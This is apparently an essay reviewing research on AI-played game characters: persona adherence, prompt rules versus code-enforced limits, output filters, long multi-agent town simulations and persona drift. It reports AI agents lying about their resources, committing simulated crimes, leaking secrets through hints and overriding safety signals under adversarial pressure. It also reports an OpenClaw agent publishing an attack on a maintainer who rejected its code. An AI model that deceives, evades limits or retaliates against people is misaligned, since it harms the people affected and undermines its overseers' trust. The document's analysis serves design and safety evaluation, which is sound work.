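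Other experiments make it more likely that the actor model is at least partly responsible. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, from saints to villains. A judging model scored how well they stayed in character, with a perfect performance earning about 5. The averages were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for selfish characters and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed good characters and selfish ones, a group that includes most characters with a grudge. Besides being too cautious, the models tended to replace subtle malice with crude aggression, so an innkeeper who ought to ruin the miller with a quiet rumour may shout at him instead.

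*RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a role's values conflicted with ordinary ethics. Twelve of the models sided with the role less than half the time, and the rates ranged from 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. The test probably overstates how often models abandon their roles, which may partly explain why they seem much more cautious here than in ANIMASK. The roles were often ordinary jobs, and a model could choose the ethical option and still be in character. In one dilemma, for example, a trade compliance officer must decide whether to report a minor problem that would delay an urgent shipment, and reporting it is hardly out of character for someone in that job.

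ANIMASK also weakens the case for judging characters by interview, as Park and colleagues did in Smallville. Lady Isolde's persona puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When Claude played her, she affirmed this at every interview and scored 100 for her traits. But she backed away at a moment that called for force, just as Claude did without the persona. Across all the characters, interview scores were almost no help in predicting how much a persona would change what the character did. A designer who wants to know whether the innkeeper will confront the miller has to run a scene with both of them.

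### Eventful but unfinished

WSE-bench seems to support leaving characters to themselves, and ANIMASK seems to count against it. The two results are compatible because richness counts developments, so a story can get steadily richer without making progress on its central question. A new suspect, a broken engagement and a flood all raise the score, but it doesn't measure whether anyone catches the culprit.

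Only four of the 6,048 stories in WSE-bench reached an ending that the software accepted. This can't be compared directly with the standstills in ANIMASK, because WSE-bench stories had only 20 steps and the accepted endings were events such as the player's death. But it means the extra richness came almost entirely from stories without an ending.

The Chinese scripts in ANIMASK also show that turmoil can go together with a lack of progress. With all six models, the final scenes were on average more turbulent than in the original scripts. The originals had mostly reached a warm and settled ending by then, while the AI-played characters were still arguing. This doesn't always happen, since the replays of the English stories were quieter at the end than the originals.

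The experiments also differed in what kept the story moving. WSE-bench had a player who did something new at every step, though a random schedule chose the action, while the characters in ANIMASK had only each other and the calendar. A real player may therefore prevent some standstills just by being impatient. Standstills would then be a greater risk in simulated towns and in scenes that unfold while the player is elsewhere.

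Neither experiment had readers or players say which stories they enjoyed. Plenty of good fiction leaves its conflict unresolved, and a player who plans to return may prefer a feud that is still going. An unresolved plot is a more serious fault in a detective game than in a game about village life.

### How far to trust the judges

Language models produced nearly all the scores in both experiments, and they can judge fiction badly. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 human-written stories and 100 AI-written ones, without telling the raters which were which. Human raters found the two sets about equally creative. The judging model rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story full marks for creativity. Its surprise ratings for the human-written stories were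 almost unrelated to people's.

Judges do better in other studies. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judging model agreed with human labels 89.9% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (91.6%). How well judges do depends heavily on what they are asked. It is easier to decide whether a dead man has poured ale than whether a story is original, and WSE-bench mostly asks the easier kind of question. Its judges agreed with people in 86% of cases on whether a story contradicted itself. Their richness score for a single story was off by 7.6 points on average, but the errors went both ways, so they should largely cancel out in averages over hundreds of stories. The 14.6-point gain is therefore probably real, but a similar difference between two individual stories could be mostly noise.

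In ANIMASK, the three researchers checked the judge's ratings of how hard a character had pushed, and it agreed with their majority view more closely than they agreed with one another. When they classified how a replay had ended, their agreement with one another was only 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the referee's verdicts agreed with their majority no better. A standstill is evidently hard to tell from a story that is moving slowly. The finding that few replays settled their central tension is more reliable than the exact number of standstills, because it also appears in the questionnaire, where the judge agreed with people much better (0.76).

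### Giving a character more drive

On this evidence, many characters need to be pushed to act as well as held back, though designers who worry about autonomy mostly think about restraint. Designers can encourage initiative in several ways.

The program can change what the characters want. In *From Personas to Plot*, Ho, Aluru and colleagues (2026) noticed that their characters' actions became repetitive after about 15 steps. Their system, MAGNET, therefore replaces any goal that the characters haven't completed in 15 steps. Every 40 steps, it also moves the story into a new area of life, such as from a conflict at work to one in the family. Without these goal changes, two judging models found an average of 120 faults per story instead of 84. The test used only five stories per version, and the models were judging quality, which they do least reliably.

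MAGNET gives all its characters the same story goal, so the model that writes the goals does part of a director's work. Replacing an unfinished goal also doesn't finish it. If the innkeeper failed to get a confession out of the miller in 15 steps, she might spend the next 15 worrying about a leaking roof. The story would be less repetitive and probably richer, but the conflict over the miller having her money would remain unresolved.

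A designer can instead give a character something to lose by waiting. *Fabula* (2026) describes a writing tool in which the model gives every important character in a scene an objective, something at stake and an obstacle. The innkeeper's objective could be to get her money back before the rent is due on Friday. She will lose the inn if she fails, and the only proof is in a ledger that the miller keeps locked away. If her persona only mentioned resentment, a cautious model could satisfy it with a cold remark. But stakes may not be enough. The characters in ANIMASK had goals, and some faced growing shortages or approaching deadlines, but most of their stories still did not reach an ending.

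The program can also watch for a stall. In *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026), a pacing component checks after each turn whether the story has moved forward. ANIMASK's referee uses a similar check to end the replay. A game could instead use it to force a decision. After two rounds without material change, the program could offer the innkeeper only actions that she can't take back, such as signing the miller's settlement or handing her evidence to the magistrate. This would be an unusual use of gating, because it would remove the option of doing nothing. She would still choose, and the author would not have to know in advance what she would choose. Nobody has tested this, and it would suit a patient or indecisive character badly.

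Finally, a designer can change the model that plays the character. Yi and colleagues found that a model's general ranking as a chatbot poorly predicted how well it played villains, so a studio has to test candidates in the role it wants to fill. ANIMASK's method would work well for this. The studio can write ten moments at which the innkeeper ought to act, run each with and without her persona, and see which models respond differently with the persona. A studio could also train a model. Lai and colleagues trained two small models on their dilemmas, and both became more likely to side with the role, while asking them to reason step by step changed little. Zhang and colleagues studied only personas written into the prompt, so it is unknown whether training would also restart a stalled story.

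Limits matter more when the actor model is bolder. In ANIMASK, GPT-5.5 crossed a line in 64% of the cases where the persona called for it, and Qwen3.7-Plus did so in 87%. A studio that switched from GPT-5.5 to Qwen3.7-Plus could find the innkeeper much readier to use threats or force, with no change to her persona. The actor model's caution is therefore a poor safeguard against anything she must never do, such as burning down the mill with the miller inside.

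## Do limits written in a prompt hold, or must code enforce them?

If a designer can't rely on the actor model's caution, the character needs explicit limits, either in the prompt or in code. An instruction in the prompt works only if the model follows it, while a check in code blocks a forbidden action whatever the model writes.

Suppose smugglers use the innkeeper's cellar, and the plot needs her to discover them there in the evening. The designer's rule is "do not enter the cellar before nightfall". In a prompt, this is one sentence among many. To obey it, the model has to know the time and recognise that going down for a barrel counts as entering the cellar. It also has to hold out against a player who insists that it is already dark. In code, the rule might look like this:

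```
if action is "enter cellar" and clock < 20:00:
    reject
```

The player's claim makes no difference here, because the program reads its own clock. But the designer has to decide when night falls and cover every way into the cellar, including the coal hatch. The check also applies only to movement, so it won't stop her from telling a guest that she was down there at noon.

Most researchers rely on the prompt. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* covers 42 studies, and 37 of them used prompt instructions to address safety problems such as bias and made-up facts. Only two built safeguards that run during play.

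### Breaking rules that are in the prompt

Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026), in *Authoring for Living Worlds*, tried both approaches on a demanding task. Language models had to turn stories into scenes with two to six actors that software could act out in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The model has to produce a graph listing every event, who takes part, where it happens and what must come first. Each event changes what can happen next. For example, an actor who sits at a desk occupies that seat and has to stand up before sitting anywhere else.

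In the first version, GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, worked in six stages, from drafting the story to filling in each scene's details. The prompt for the last stage had about 3,800 lines of rules, examples and data. GPT-5 produced complete graphs for 45 of 50 stories, but the engine could run none of them. All 45 required something that no location offered, such as using a laptop in a living room that has none. In 21, an actor sat down again without having stood up. In eight, the model got the name of an action slightly wrong, and in five, an actor put down an object he had never picked up. GPT-5 broke some rules that were in its prompt word for word.

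The second version used Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, which could build the graph only through a set of more than 30 tools. Some tools look up what exists in the game. Others add an action, after which the program returns the actions that can validly follow. For example, an actor who has sat down at a desk with a laptop can open the laptop or stand up. If the model makes an impossible request, the program rejects it and returns the reason, and the model tries something else. Every finished graph therefore satisfies the rules that the tools check. The engine ran 20 of 25 stories to the end. The other five crashed or stalled, although they had broken no rule.

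The checks did not make the stories generic. The 25 stories were descriptions of existing scenes, so the researchers could compare each new graph with the original. The 20 new graphs that ran scored 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 for matching the original's events and participants, while random scenes of the same kind scored 0.55.

Cudlenco and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to where the constraints are, since the cheaper model did better. They are probably mostly right, but other things changed too. The second version worked in small steps, could look things up and was told what it had done wrong. The first got another try only if a call failed or its output was malformed. The engine had already acted out the 25 stories, so they were known to be possible, but the paper doesn't say this about the 50. A fairer test would use the same stories for both versions and tell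 the first which rules it had broken. The researchers doubt such repairs would work, because fixing one event can invalidate later ones.

Models newer than GPT-5 follow instructions better, but whether they obey can depend on small details of the prompt. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) gave models scenes in which a character was too far away to hear a conversation or didn't know the language. The prompt contained both the conversation and a record of what the character could perceive. A companion then asked, for example, what had been said. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang paired each scene with a twin that had a different hidden fact, and subtracted mentions of the twin's fact.

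After this correction, characters played by 11 downloadable models revealed speech they could not hear in 72% of replies, even though most of these models answered correctly when asked directly whether the character could hear it. Five of six leading commercial models did so in 9% of replies or less in every condition, while the sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 36% in one condition. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 0% to 21% when Zhang rearranged the prompt, and Gemma-4-31B's rose from 0% to 62% when only the layout of the scene record changed. A studio therefore has to test a character again after rearranging or reformatting its prompt.

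Code solved this problem by controlling what the model read. The program replaced each event the character couldn't perceive with what she would have noticed, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across the downloadable models and four kinds of hidden event, leaks fell from 61% to zero, and characters still discussed what they were allowed to know. If an innkeeper isn't supposed to know about the smugglers yet, the safest prompt leaves them out.

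### Guaranteeing the order of events

A rule about order can be written as a formula in temporal logic, a branch of logic that deals with what holds at different times. Rothkopf, Zeng and Santolucito (2025), in *Procedural Adherence and Interpretability Through Neuro-Symbolic Generative Agents*, used this method in a text adventure that ran on GPT-4. To keep the player out of a cave until after a visit to the market, they wrote

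¬inCave W inMarket

The symbol ¬ means "not" and W means "until", so the cave stays closed until the player visits the market, or for good if the player never does. Software turns the formula into a controller, a small program that tracks which stage the story has reached.

On each turn, a language model reads the last passage and answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player is in the market. The controller uses the answers to choose an instruction for the next passage. Until the player has been to the market, it can't choose the instruction that leads to the cave. A language model then writes the passage.

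The cellar rule could be ¬inCellar W dark, but this applies only until the first nightfall, so the innkeeper could go down at noon the next day. A stricter version, □(inCellar → dark), allows her in the cellar only when it is dark. This also requires her to be out by dawn, which the designer may not have intended. If the rule is an instruction in a prompt, the model has to settle such questions during play. The software can also report a conflict between rules before the game starts, for instance if another rule sends her to the cellar for wine at noon. A model given both rules in its prompt may just break one of them.

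Rothkopf and colleagues played 75 games of 20 passages for each set of rules, with and without the controller. The table shows the share of games with no violations.

| Rules | Controller | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a town and a market before the cave | 96% | 87% |
| The same, and start in a forest | 96% | 89% |
| Town and market first, and go from the cave to a town after three safe choices | 99% | 15% |
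| All of these | 97% | 16% |

The prompt worked fairly well until the rules required counting. GPT-4 lost count of the safe choices in 101 of the 150 games that included them, whereas the controller counts them in code. Current models would rarely make this mistake, so the gap between the prompt and the controller would probably be much smaller today.

The controller always chose a permitted instruction, but in a few cases GPT-4 still wrote a passage set in the wrong place. The logic guarantees the order of the instructions, but not that GPT-4 will follow them.

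### Checking changes to the world

Another method is to check each change before it becomes part of the game world. Huang, Li and Fang (2026), in *Orchestrated Reality*, describe a game that stores its world in structured files, which record such things as the time and where everyone is. On each turn, the model returns a piece of narration and a list of proposed changes to the files. The program saves a change only if it passes three tests:

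valid = correct format ∧ permitted for this actor ∧ allowed by the game's rules

where ∧ means "and". If the innkeeper heads for the cellar at two in the afternoon, the model proposes changing her position to "cellar". The format is correct and she may change her own position, but the nightfall rule rejects the change, so she stays in the bar. The program tests each change separately. If the model also proposes that she pick up a bottle in the cellar, the rule for picking things up has to check where she is, or she will get the wine without making the trip.

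The model writes the narration in the same call, and nothing checks it. The player may read that a character lifted a hatch and climbed down while the files still place her behind the bar. Details the files don't record can also change. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger kept moving from one hand to the other.

Huang and colleagues collected 15 incidents from real play that show the system working, but they report no effect size. Their trial comparisons covered only one to three scenes, and the judging model's scores varied too much to estimate one. The method should keep forbidden changes out of the files as long as the rules cover those changes, but nobody has measured whether it makes a better game.

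A game can avoid the mismatch between the model's text and the game world by giving the model less to do. In the puzzle game *IF:CARGO* (2026), players program robots with ordinary sentences. The model only translates each sentence into a condition and an action, which the engine checks and carries out. This works for a puzzle, but a character in a story has to talk.

### What code cannot check

Code that checks each action separately can miss cruelty carried out through a series of valid actions. An AI-played innkeeper could go down to the cellar, call the stable boy to help her and lock him in, and each step would be allowed. A rule could forbid locking a door with somebody behind it, but the innkeeper could still be cruel in other ways. Tone is even harder to check, since "mind the steps" can be a kindness or a threat.

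Code can catch a secret only if the character states it outright. In a word-guessing game in *SocialGym* (2026), some players know a secret word and should keep it from the player who has to guess it. The game engine restricts players' moves but not their discussion. Excluding games in which somebody had already given the word as a clue, players run by GPT-5-mini said it in discussion in 68% of games, and those run by GPT-4o did so in 96%. A program could block these lines by searching for the word.

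Hints would get past such a search. Holtzman and West (*Can You Keep a Secret?*, 2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but one model whose secret was "violin" described a slender stringed instrument and a bow. A model shown two stories could pick the one written with a given secret up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. Stronger instructions to hide the word mostly pushed the stories in the opposite direction, which was also detectable. With "patience" as the secret, one model wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and speeds off in his car. Short jokes gave nothing away, mainly because the models kept telling the same ones, so it is unclear how much a character's brief replies would reveal.

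If the innkeeper has to know where the contraband is, the prompt must eventually include that secret, but the designer can leave it out until the scene in which the innkeeper needs it.

#### Instructions for matters of judgement

Prompts can express limits that code can't, such as "be menacing but never humiliate the player". Revising a prompt carefully helps, but only up to a point. In 2025, Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara repeatedly revised the prompts for three AI players running on a small Llama model (*Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting*). All three players took more actions that suited the story. One player's disruptions fell from about 2.3 per run to 1.1 during the revisions, but rose to 3 per run when the researchers ran the final prompts ten more times.

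Instructions can also conflict. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested a villain whose prompt told it to stay menacing, stay in character and respect the player's safety signals. Simulated users put pressure on these rules in 240 conversations per model. Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B overrode the safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73%. Ordinary players would probably see lower rates, because the test searches for behaviour that makes models fail. Ghate and colleagues suspect that a model's training determines which rule it breaks.

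A designer can add a stop button or an agreed stop word that lets the program end the scene without relying on the model. The model then has to judge only less explicit signs that a player has had enough.

#### Trained dispositions

Training can influence every line a model writes, including its tone. *Open Character Training* (2025) reports that models trained to have a trait often express it more believably than models given it by other methods. Its trained malicious character was subtler than the cartoonish villains in earlier work, though that comparison is based on examples rather than measurements.

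But a trained habit also persists in roles it doesn't suit. When Yi and colleagues tested models playing fictional villains, the models lost the most marks for failing to be manipulative, deceitful or cruel when the role required it. Training a model to avoid cruelty may protect the player, but it also makes the miller a weaker villain.

#### Output filters

An output filter is a second model that reads a character's line before the player does. It needs to read the whole conversation, as *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows. In that study, ten models played companions to simulated users who pressed for harmful behaviour. The companions gave in during 9.8% of conversations with one reply and 28.1% of those with seven.

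Two existing filters, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, never correctly identified replies that were controlling, manipulative, unfaithful or dismissive of the user, even when given a list of these categories. Liao and colleagues trained their own filter on the failures they had found. On a scale from 0 to 100, with deductions for both missed harm and false alarms, it scored 78 for control and 76 for infidelity, but only 46 for manipulation and 24 for disregard. Filters are therefore least reliable at catching the subtle behaviour that code can't detect either.

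Filters can also flag harmless fiction as dangerous. *YouthSafe* (2025) describes one that flagged a theatrical role-play as violent because it contained words such as "victims" and "murder", which would be a problem in a murder mystery. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) proposes training the model that plays the character to avoid borderline cases, where a filter is most likely to make mistakes.

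A person can check the tone of the most important lines before release. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* describes a system called BPST, in which a language model writes several versions of each piece of dialogue in advance and a simple algorithm chooses among them during play. The character can then say only what somebody has approved, which prevents her from improvising.

### When the player sees the limit

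An innkeeper looks broken if code stops her at the cellar door and she turns round and tries again, or if a filter suddenly replaces her threat with a polite refusal. Players of the fantasy game SENNA strongly disliked bare refusals, although those refusals blocked the players' own actions, not a character's.

The program can hide a failed attempt by running the check before it shows anything. In the scenes that Cudlenco and colleagues produced, the model received the rejection and made a new plan, so viewers saw only the finished result. A live game can do the same, but each new plan takes another call to the model. In the studies that *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* covers, systems using large cloud models took 2.6 to 15 seconds to respond, so one rejection could double the wait.

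Offering the character only valid actions avoids the second call. But if "enter cellar" is missing from her options, she has no explanation when the player asks why she won't go down. The model may invent one, such as a lost key, and the player may spend an hour looking for the key.

A limit, like a director's instruction, is better when it has a reason that is true in the game world. For example, the cellar door could be locked, with the key on the steward's belt until dusk. The innkeeper can then complain about the steward, and the player can see the key. Huang and colleagues suspect that players feel the consequences of their actions more strongly when the game narrates why something failed, but they base this on informal use by about five testers. Joshi and colleagues worry, by contrast, that steering characters back to the story interrupts the game and reduces immersion. Neither team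 has tested its view with players. Both could be right, since a locked door fits the game world better than an abrupt change of subject does.

Giving a limit a reason inside the story also invites players to get around it. If the steward keeps the cellar locked until evening, some players will try to steal the key. The designer should let the theft succeed if the limit only protects the pacing. But if the game has no daytime version of the cellar, the obstacle has to be one that players can't remove, such as a collapsed stairway that workmen need until evening to clear.

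Limits that protect the player are different, because a reason given inside the story can make them unclear. If a player asks to stop and the villain leaves, saying he has an appointment, she can't tell whether the scene is over or he is about to come back. The game should tell her outside the story that the scene has stopped.

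## What do characters do when left running for weeks?

A limit that almost always holds can still fail in a long run. If every action carries the same risk, a character that breaks a rule once in every 1,000 actions has a 98% chance of completing a 20-action scene without a violation, but less than a 2% chance of completing a run of 4,000 actions without one. Characters who live together for weeks also remember what the others did to them and may retaliate.

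In 2024, the company Altera ran between 10 and more than 1,000 agents together in the building game Minecraft. *Project Sid* (2024) reports that the agents took on specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and spread a religion. According to *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), that run lasted only four hours. Akkil and colleagues used fewer characters for longer, putting ten in a simulated town and running five copies of it for 15 days.

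Akkil and colleagues work for Emergence AI, a New York company that develops autonomous AI mainly for businesses, according to its chief executive in Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026). At the end of its own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company calls for formally verified safety systems in future autonomous AI. The company therefore has a commercial interest in how people judge the risks of agents.

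### A town with laws and no police

The town has more than 40 locations, keeps New York time and weather, and gives its characters access to the news and the internet. The program puts each character's role in the prompt, but the role doesn't restrict what the character can do. Several roles encourage characters to cause trouble. Anchor, the conflict mediator, has instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", through physical confrontation if necessary. Blackbox, who gathers intelligence, has instructions to "take what you can".

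The characters have more than 120 tools, each for one kind of action. About 30 are always available, and about 40 appear when a character's recent reasoning makes them relevant. The rest depend on conditions that code checks. A character can vote only at the town hall, accept an invitation only after receiving one, and use some joint actions only if the other character has consented.

Votes have lasting effects. A proposal needs 70% approval, so in a town of ten, its author has to persuade six others. If it passes, an administrator program carries it out, which can change the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove a character.

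Characters can also die by running out of energy, which falls constantly. Recharging costs credits. Each character starts with three credits and earns more mainly by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant.

Nothing in the code prevents crime. For a punch or a theft, the program checks only that the two characters are close together. The prohibitions are in the text given to the model, which also gives characters reasons to commit crimes. Every character has a need called influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to replenish it before adding that violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues wanted real moral dilemmas, and this is a reasonable way to create them. The experiment therefore tests how well characters obey written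 prohibitions when the same prompt offers a reward for breaking them. It provides little evidence about limits enforced by code, since a simple check on the arson tool would have prevented every fire.

### How the five towns ended

In four of the towns, one model played all ten characters, and in the fifth, the characters were divided among four models. A crime here is a successful punch, theft or act of arson. Most of the crime totals come from the company's account, and the other figures come from the paper.

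| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number, 55% to 85% in favour | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (after about 4 days) | 183 | Few | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within 7 days) | 2 | None | 0 | 0 |
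| All four | 3 | 352, or 237 in the paper | Most of any town, about 55% in favour | 15 | 12 |

Claude's characters adopted a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction, and all ten survived. They hardly ever voted against anything, although they were prompted not to support every proposal. They also lied more often than the others. Typically, a character told its neighbours that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, when the town's ledger showed it had some. The total of 18 deceptions is somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted a lie told to five neighbours as five.

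In Grok's town, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first day and Anchor hit back within a minute. About an hour later, Flora, the resource strategist, threatened Anchor and then stole from it. By evening, five characters had broken the law. Grok's characters were arguably playing their parts, but Akkil and colleagues measured whether characters obeyed the law, not whether they stayed true to their roles. For characters such as Blackbox and Anchor, those two goals conflict.

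GPT-5-mini's characters did little of anything. They never voted, and they neglected what they needed to do to survive, so their low crime figure is not evidence of restraint.

Gemini's characters burned buildings throughout the run while telling each other elaborate stories. Some boasted of rewriting the ledger, though none of their tools can do that. By contrast, most of the replays in ANIMASK stalled before anyone did anything final. The instructions probably explain some of the difference. ANIMASK told its models that waiting was acceptable, while the Emergence World prompt has a heading demanding a bias toward action and a warning that passive characters lose energy faster.

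The strangest events happened in the mixed town. Mira, the behaviour analyst, cast the deciding vote for its own removal, probably in this town, and in its diary called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The company presents this as a milestone. But the model's diary entry may not give the real cause of its vote, and the vote was fatal only because the designers had let the town remove characters permanently.

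Later, the survivors passed a proposal to create a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as carried out, although Lux never appeared, and the survivors prepared a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer. When the researchers checked the characters' statements for falsehoods, they counted a claim about Lux as a fabrication, but the character who made it may have trusted the town hall's record. Over two weeks, one wrong entry in the program's records can give a whole cast a false belief to act on.

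Crime in the mixed town rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or that the characters developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that few characters were left to commit crimes, since according to the company, seven of the ten had died by the time crime levelled off.

### The same model in different company

Akkil and colleagues argue that a character's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. They compared how often each model broke the law in its own town and in the mixed one.

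| Model | Share of actions that broke the law, own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The paper calls this *normative drift* and credits Grok's improvement to a law-abiding majority around it, but elsewhere it says that Claude's characters in the same town were exposed to a majority that broke the law. The first description fits the figures better, because two characters, Flora and Mira, both played by Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations.

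Roles could also explain Grok's improvement. In Grok's own town, the first fights were among Blackbox, Anchor and Flora. In the mixed town, Grok still played Blackbox, but Gemini played the other two. Only one model played each role in the mixed town, so the comparison can't separate the effect of Grok's new neighbours from the effect of playing only three of the ten roles.

The increase for Claude comes from one character on one day. Kade, the risk researcher, committed no crimes in Claude's town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora, then stole from it twice. Those were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

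The company attributes this to a safe agent learning unsafe norms from its peers. But Kade may have had the same disposition all along and only now met its first serious provocation, since in Claude's town nobody had burned down its home. All three violations targeted Flora, and if Kade had learned that theft was normal, it would probably have robbed somebody else too. The platform could test this by adding one arsonist to a town of Claude characters and seeing whether they retaliate only against the arsonist.

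The practical problem for a designer is similar under either explanation. An innkeeper who passes every test alone may behave differently after ten days living near a violent miller. A studio therefore has to test her with the cast she will live with, including its worst-behaved character.

### What one reported run can show

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and report one representative run of each. They say the figures varied between runs but the general outcome stayed the same.

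The number matters a great deal. If a town collapses in every one of n runs, the lowest rate of collapse that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the rate r for which

rⁿ = 0.05

With one run, r is 5%, so the town might survive 19 times out of 20. With three runs r is 37%, and with ten it is 74%. Readers can't tell where in this range the evidence falls. Ten characters in one town don't count as ten runs, because one arsonist affects them all.

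It is also unclear how similar the "general outcomes" were. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, and the labels don't always match their own definitions. They labeled GPT-5-mini's town dysfunctional, which they define as having an intact population, but everyone in it died. Their definition of collapse requires fewer than half the characters to be left, and by that definition the mixed town had collapsed too.

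The experiment shows that characters with the same roles, rules and starting conditions can end up in very different societies, and that characters can break written prohibitions hundreds of times in two weeks. Its results don't support a ranking of the models, as Akkil and colleagues acknowledge. They also used cheaper versions of each company's models, which newer versions have since replaced.

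They suggest that the first few days may predict how a town will end, because the towns were already clearly different within a week. If so, a studio could stop a bad run early. But noticing an early difference after the fact is easier than predicting an outcome. A fair test would be to write down predictions for 20 new towns on the third day and check them on the fifteenth.

A second season began on 29 June 2026 with the same characters, additional models and unexpected events. Over 16 days in seven towns, the company introduced phishing attacks and false information. In one case, characters believed another character's false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" a resident, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A programmed check could partly address this, for instance by requiring an accusation to match the event log before the town can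 vote on a removal.

### Conversations that settle into a pattern

Characters can drift even without crimes, deaths or scarce resources. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns each, with one model assigned to argue for and the other against. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations ended in a region typical of that model, which they call an *attractor*, whatever the subject. Repeating some of the debates gave similar endings, as did dropping the assigned sides.

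They then paired different models and measured how far each moved towards its partner's usual ending. As in Smallville's memory system, software converted each text, here every final message, into a list of numbers. If a is where model A ends with a copy of itself, b is where model B does, and m is where A ends when it talks to B, then

pull on A = (m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²

where the dot multiplies matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. A pull of 0 means that the partner made no difference in this direction, and 1 means that A went all the way to B's usual ending. Suppose the models differed only in how much they flatter, with A normally ending at 2 and B at 8. If A ends at 6 after talking to B, the pull is (6 − 2) / (8 − 2), or 0.67.

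That is about the average for GPT-4.1 nano, the most easily influenced model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant, at 0.27. Its partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while other models drew their partners into flattery. Final messages moved even further in directions unrelated to the partner, by about 0.8 of the distance between the two usual endings. Some of that movement may be ordinary variation between messages, but it means that averaging the two models isn't enough to predict a pair's ending.

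These were short debates between older or smaller models with no persona beyond a side to argue, so they are only indirect evidence about characters in a town. Some models moved towards neutrality whichever side they had been given, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. This suggests that a long feud between characters could fade. A feuding innkeeper and miller played by such models might be on friendly terms by the twentieth exchange.

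Other work found similar patterns. When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely to each other in 2025, over 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols, according to Ko and Geiping. One proposed explanation is that each copy matches the other's positive tone and slightly strengthens it. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), which had models pass text along a chain, found stronger attractors (states the text tends to drift toward) when the task left the models more freedom.

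If that last result carries over to characters, giving them fewer instructions so they can pursue their own goals may bring out more of the actor model's habits and less of the persona. A rule like Kotoko's, which makes replies less likely as a conversation goes on, leaves a pair of characters less time to drift, but it can't stop them from resuming the next day with memories of how warmly they parted.

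A program can make drift permanent by letting a character edit its own persona. Emergence World's characters can write beliefs into a section called the soul, which is meant to override everything else in the prompt. Suppose the innkeeper writes after one friendly evening that she has forgiven the miller. Every later prompt will contain that sentence, which may end the feud the author gave her. A designer who wants her to change slowly could let her edit her opinions but keep her central motives in a file only the author can change.

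### A persona with a GitHub account

OpenClaw, an assistant program, also stores its personality in an editable text file, SOUL.md. In February 2026, an agent running on it attacked a real person. *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent, called MJ Rathbun, had submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The volunteers who maintain matplotlib were receiving many poor AI-written submissions. They therefore required any new code to involve a human who understood the changes, according to Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the agent's submission.

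Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking a Python developer. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the post accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy, and that the agent later apologised.

The agent's owner then came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the owner's statement and the personality file in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Nobody has verified the statement, but we can use it to tentatively separate what the owner decided from what was left to the agent.

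| | What the owner reports doing | What the agent apparently did |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software | Chose matplotlib and offered a change |
| Timers | Told it to create reminders for almost everything and manage them itself | Kept checking for replies and acting on them |
| Publishing | Told it to set up a website and blog often | Researched Shambaugh, then wrote and posted the attack |
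| Replies | Usually answered its questions with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me" | Linked the attack in its reply to him |
| After the criticism | Told it to "act more professional" and left it running | Posted an apology |

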